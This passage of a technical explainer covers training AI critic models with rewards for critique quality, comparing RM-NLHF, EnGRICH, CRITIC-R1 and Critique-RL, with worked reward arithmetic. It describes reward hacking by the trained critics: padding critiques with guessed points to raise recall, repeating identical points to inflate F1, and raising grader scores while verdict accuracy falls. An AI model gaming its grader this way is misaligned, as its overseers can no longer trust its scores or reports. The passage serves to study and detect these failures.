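| All points, F1 | 42 | 38 | 37 |
| Core points, precision | 44 | 40 | 37 |
| Core points, recall | 45 | 42 | 36 |
| Core points, F1 | 45 | 42 | 36 |

Every grader did better with a human critique to compare against, and the weaker ones improved most. GPT-5-mini was no better than chance at direct judgment but agreed with 42 of the 49 labels when it compared core points. Removing nitpicks helped precision and F1 for the two stronger graders. It made no overall difference for recall, with 123 agreements across the three graders either way.

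Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall over all points scored highest, but it beat F1 on core points by only one critique. Wang and colleagues chose core-point F1 with GPT-5-mini, which cost less than a seventh as much per token. This grader was right on 42 of 49 critiques, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 93%, so it could be wrong on as many as about a quarter of critiques.

### How the gated reward works

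The reward in RM-NLHF has three levels:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × *b* if the verdict is right

Here *b* is 1 if the F1 on core points is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A good critique adds a bonus only when the verdict is correct.

Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the same pair. Two have the right verdict and a good critique, four have the right verdict by luck, and two have the wrong verdict. In GRPO, what counts is each reward minus the group average:

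| Reward | Good critique, right verdict | Lucky verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Gated, λ = 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only if both are right | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Verdict-only training encourages lucky guesses as much as good critiques. The gated reward neither encourages nor discourages lucky guesses in this group, and the reward Lai and colleagues used discourages them. But Lai and colleagues' reward gives a lucky verdict the same score as a wrong one, so if the critic can't yet write good critiques, every reward in the group is 0 and the critic learns nothing. In that case, the gated reward still teaches the critic to improve its verdicts.

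A gate also gives no signal when every verdict in the group is wrong. For EnGRICH, Li and colleagues handled this by showing the critic which key points one of its failed critiques had missed or misstated. They then had it write another, without revealing the right verdict. If the second attempt got the verdict right, it replaced the first. Removing this step lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 70.3 to 69.3.

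### What RM-NLHF achieved

Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had them. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the reward and kept updating it as the critic changed. When they instead used the critique reward for some pairs and a verdict-only reward for the others, the critic did worse than with a verdict-only reward for all pairs.

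The fairest test of the method compares two 7B critics that differ only in whether the reward included critique quality. The critic trained with the full reward did better on all seven preference benchmarks, averaging 63.4% accuracy against 61.6%. Its published overall score is 64.8%, which is higher than the average of its seven benchmark scores. Without the gate, the average was 62.8%, so the gate added about 0.6 points, not the 2 points that using the published score would give.

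The gains were larger when other systems used the critic. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, a 7B model solved 77.1% in one attempt. When the verdict-only critic picked the best of two, four or eight attempts, this fell to 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%. With the RM-NLHF critic, the results were 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%.

Wang and colleagues also used each critic to train a chatbot and had four other models compare the chatbots' answers. The chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the result.

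Li and colleagues later found much less benefit when they reran RM-NLHF on newer models with a smaller training set (12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without). On Qwen3-4B, RM-NLHF scored 66.3 and verdict-only training scored 65.9. On Gemma 3 12B, the scores were 67.2 and 67.4. Their own method, EnGRICH, scored 69.2 and 70.3 on the two models, though researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

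EnGRICH also uses a gate, but its bonus rises gradually with F1 instead of switching on at 0.5. When Li and colleagues removed that bonus for Gemma 3 12B, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. Critique rewards can help, but how much depends heavily on their design.

### Why recall passed the test and failed in training

Wang and colleagues first tried recall as the critique reward. The critic learned to write too many points, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

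The same thing happens with models that aren't critics. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for naming the emotions in a video. Extra words could match the reference and synonyms weren't penalized, so the model produced long lists of emotions. To discourage this, the paper multiplied the reward by a penalty for listing too many words.

Recall had done well on the 49 critiques because their writer had no reason to pad them with extra points. In ordinary critiques, matching more of a person's points is a good sign that the critic understood the responses. This no longer holds when a critic is trained to increase recall, because adding guesses is easier than understanding the responses. The hand-labeled set could have revealed the problem only if it had included padded critiques.

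F1 makes extra points costly, but not always costly enough. Suppose a critique has *n* points, the reference has *k*, and *m* of them match one to one. Then:

F1 = 2*m* / (*n* + *k*)

Adding a point that has a probability *p* of matching changes the expected F1 to 2(*m* + *p*) / (*n* + *k* + 1). This is an improvement whenever *p* is greater than *m* / (*n* + *k*), which is half the current F1. Critique A of the averaging function has an F1 of 0.67, so another point is worth adding only if it has more than a 33% chance of matching. For a critique with an F1 of 0.20, the threshold is 10%. Weak critics therefore still have an incentive to guess, though it shrinks as they improve.

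After long training on F1, the critic exploited the reward in another way, by repeating identical points. Its critiques became very long, and its critique reward rose while its verdict reward fell. Suppose the grader counts each copy as a match, and a critique makes two of four reference points and three false ones. Its precision is 2/5, its recall is 2/4, and its F1 of 0.44 earns no bonus. If it states each true point twice, its precision rises to 4/7 and its F1 to 0.53, which earns the bonus even though the critique contains nothing new. Wang and colleagues then told the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

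One-to-one matching blocks this trick, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses such matching to both test and train critics. Its reward for reasons is *average precision*, which gives more credit for matches near the top of an ordered list. However, unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't lower the reward. If the first two reasons match two of four reference reasons, the reward is 0.50, and it stays at 0.50 if the critic adds ten false reasons after them. The evaluation limited every critic to the same number of reasons, such as five, but the training did not.

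EnGRICH's version of F1 also does not penalize false claims that fall outside its list of key points. Li and colleagues therefore report critique length alongside quality. The critiques were about as long as those from other training methods, which suggests that the critic did not exploit this gap.

### Unequal rewards in CRITIC-R1

A reward can also control which mistakes a critic makes. *CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic for systems that search documents before answering a question. Untrained critics raised too many false alarms, which led the system to change correct answers. The trained critic gives a verdict, the location of the error, a reason and a suggested fix.

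Training had two main stages. The first rewarded the output format and the verdict and penalized empty or generic feedback, such as "search again" with no indication of what to look for. The second added rewards for the location, reason and fix, but only when the verdict was right. The verdict rewards were deliberately uneven:

| Critic's verdict | Answer labeled correct | Answer labeled incorrect | Answer labeled unsure |
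|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Incorrect" | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| "Unsure" | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

These numbers determine how confident the critic should be before it rejects an answer. If it assigns probability *p* to the answer being incorrect, a verdict of "correct" has an average reward of 0.7 − *p*, and one of "incorrect" has 1.5*p* − 1. Rejecting the answer gives a higher average reward only when *p* is above 0.68.

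"Unsure" never has the highest expected reward, whatever the critic believes. Even at *p* = 0.68, where the other two verdicts are least attractive, each has an expected reward of 0.02, compared with −0.1 for "unsure". Xiao and colleagues wanted to let the critic abstain, but this reward trains it not to, and the critic said "unsure" less often after training.

The false rejection rate fell from 12.9% to 4.6%, averaged over five sets of questions. The share of wrong answers that the critic caught also fell, from 33.1% to 17.7%. Youden's J dropped from 0.20 to 0.13, so the verdicts distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

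The system's answers improved anyway:

| Share of correct final answers | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| Untrained critic | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| After the first stage | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| After both stages | 50.6% | 57.5% |

The untrained critic did more harm than good. The first training stage removed the harm, mostly by teaching the critic to leave correct answers alone, and the second made its corrections more useful. For this system, avoiding bad edits mattered more than catching every error. The same critic would be poorly suited to a safety review, where missing 82% of errors could be unacceptable.

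The rewards for explanations are also unreliable, because they depend on how many words the critic's reason and fix share with a reference written by another model. They can penalize a correct explanation for using different words and favor a wrong one that uses the reference's vocabulary.

### Rewarding the revised answer

A critic's reward can also depend on the quality of the answer that a reviser produces using its critique. *Critique-RL* reports that training on this reward alone often produces unsatisfactory critics. One likely reason is that the reward depends only loosely on the critique. If the reviser would fix the answer anyway, good and bad critiques get the same reward, so the critic learns nothing from comparing them. A critic may also learn to supply the answer instead of explaining the mistake.

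Kim and colleagues trained critics separately on three rewards, so the rewards can be compared. The first was a rating of the critique alone on six qualities, including whether it was specific and faithful to the response. The second depended only on whether the revised answer was better, the same or worse. The third was a joint rating of the critique and the revision, which is harder to earn by luck but depends on the judge being right about both.

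### What to watch during training

A rising reward is weak evidence that a critic is improving, since the reward also rises when the critic learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring. Critique length, the number of points raised and verdict accuracy are easy to measure, and tracking all three reveals most of the failures described above. Verdict accuracy should be reported separately for flawed and correct responses.

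| Pattern during training | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Recall and the number of points rise, but precision falls | The critic is guessing to find more matches |
| Length rises, but the number of distinct points does not | The critic is repeating itself |
| Critique reward rises, but verdict accuracy falls | The critic is exploiting the grader |
| Verdict accuracy rises, but fewer reasons match the reference | The critic is relying on superficial cues |
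| False rejections fall, and so does the share of flaws caught | The critic is becoming more reluctant to object |

The last pattern may be what the team wants, as it was for CRITIC-R1.

Using a different grader for the final evaluation helps detect critiques that score well with the training grader without being good. Lai and colleagues trained with gpt-oss-120b as the grader and evaluated with Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons used in both training and evaluation, so both graders could miss the same problems it missed.

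People therefore also need to score some of the trained critic's critiques, on responses that weren't used in training. Lai and colleagues found close agreement between Gemini 3 Pro and human annotators on 53 critiques (an F1 of 0.90), but an untrained Qwen3-14B had written all of them. Agreement could be lower on critiques from a model that has learned over thousands of attempts what a grader rewards. In a related case, when Wang and colleagues stopped updating their reward predictor, it became steadily less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

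It makes sense to repeat the human scoring at several points in training, mixing critiques from different versions so that the scorers can't tell which come from the newest. If the grader's scores keep rising after the human scores level off, further training is probably teaching the critic to raise the grader's scores without writing better critiques, and the team should keep an earlier version. The human scores should stay out of the reward, and a team that uses them to choose among many versions needs a fresh sample to measure the one it chooses.
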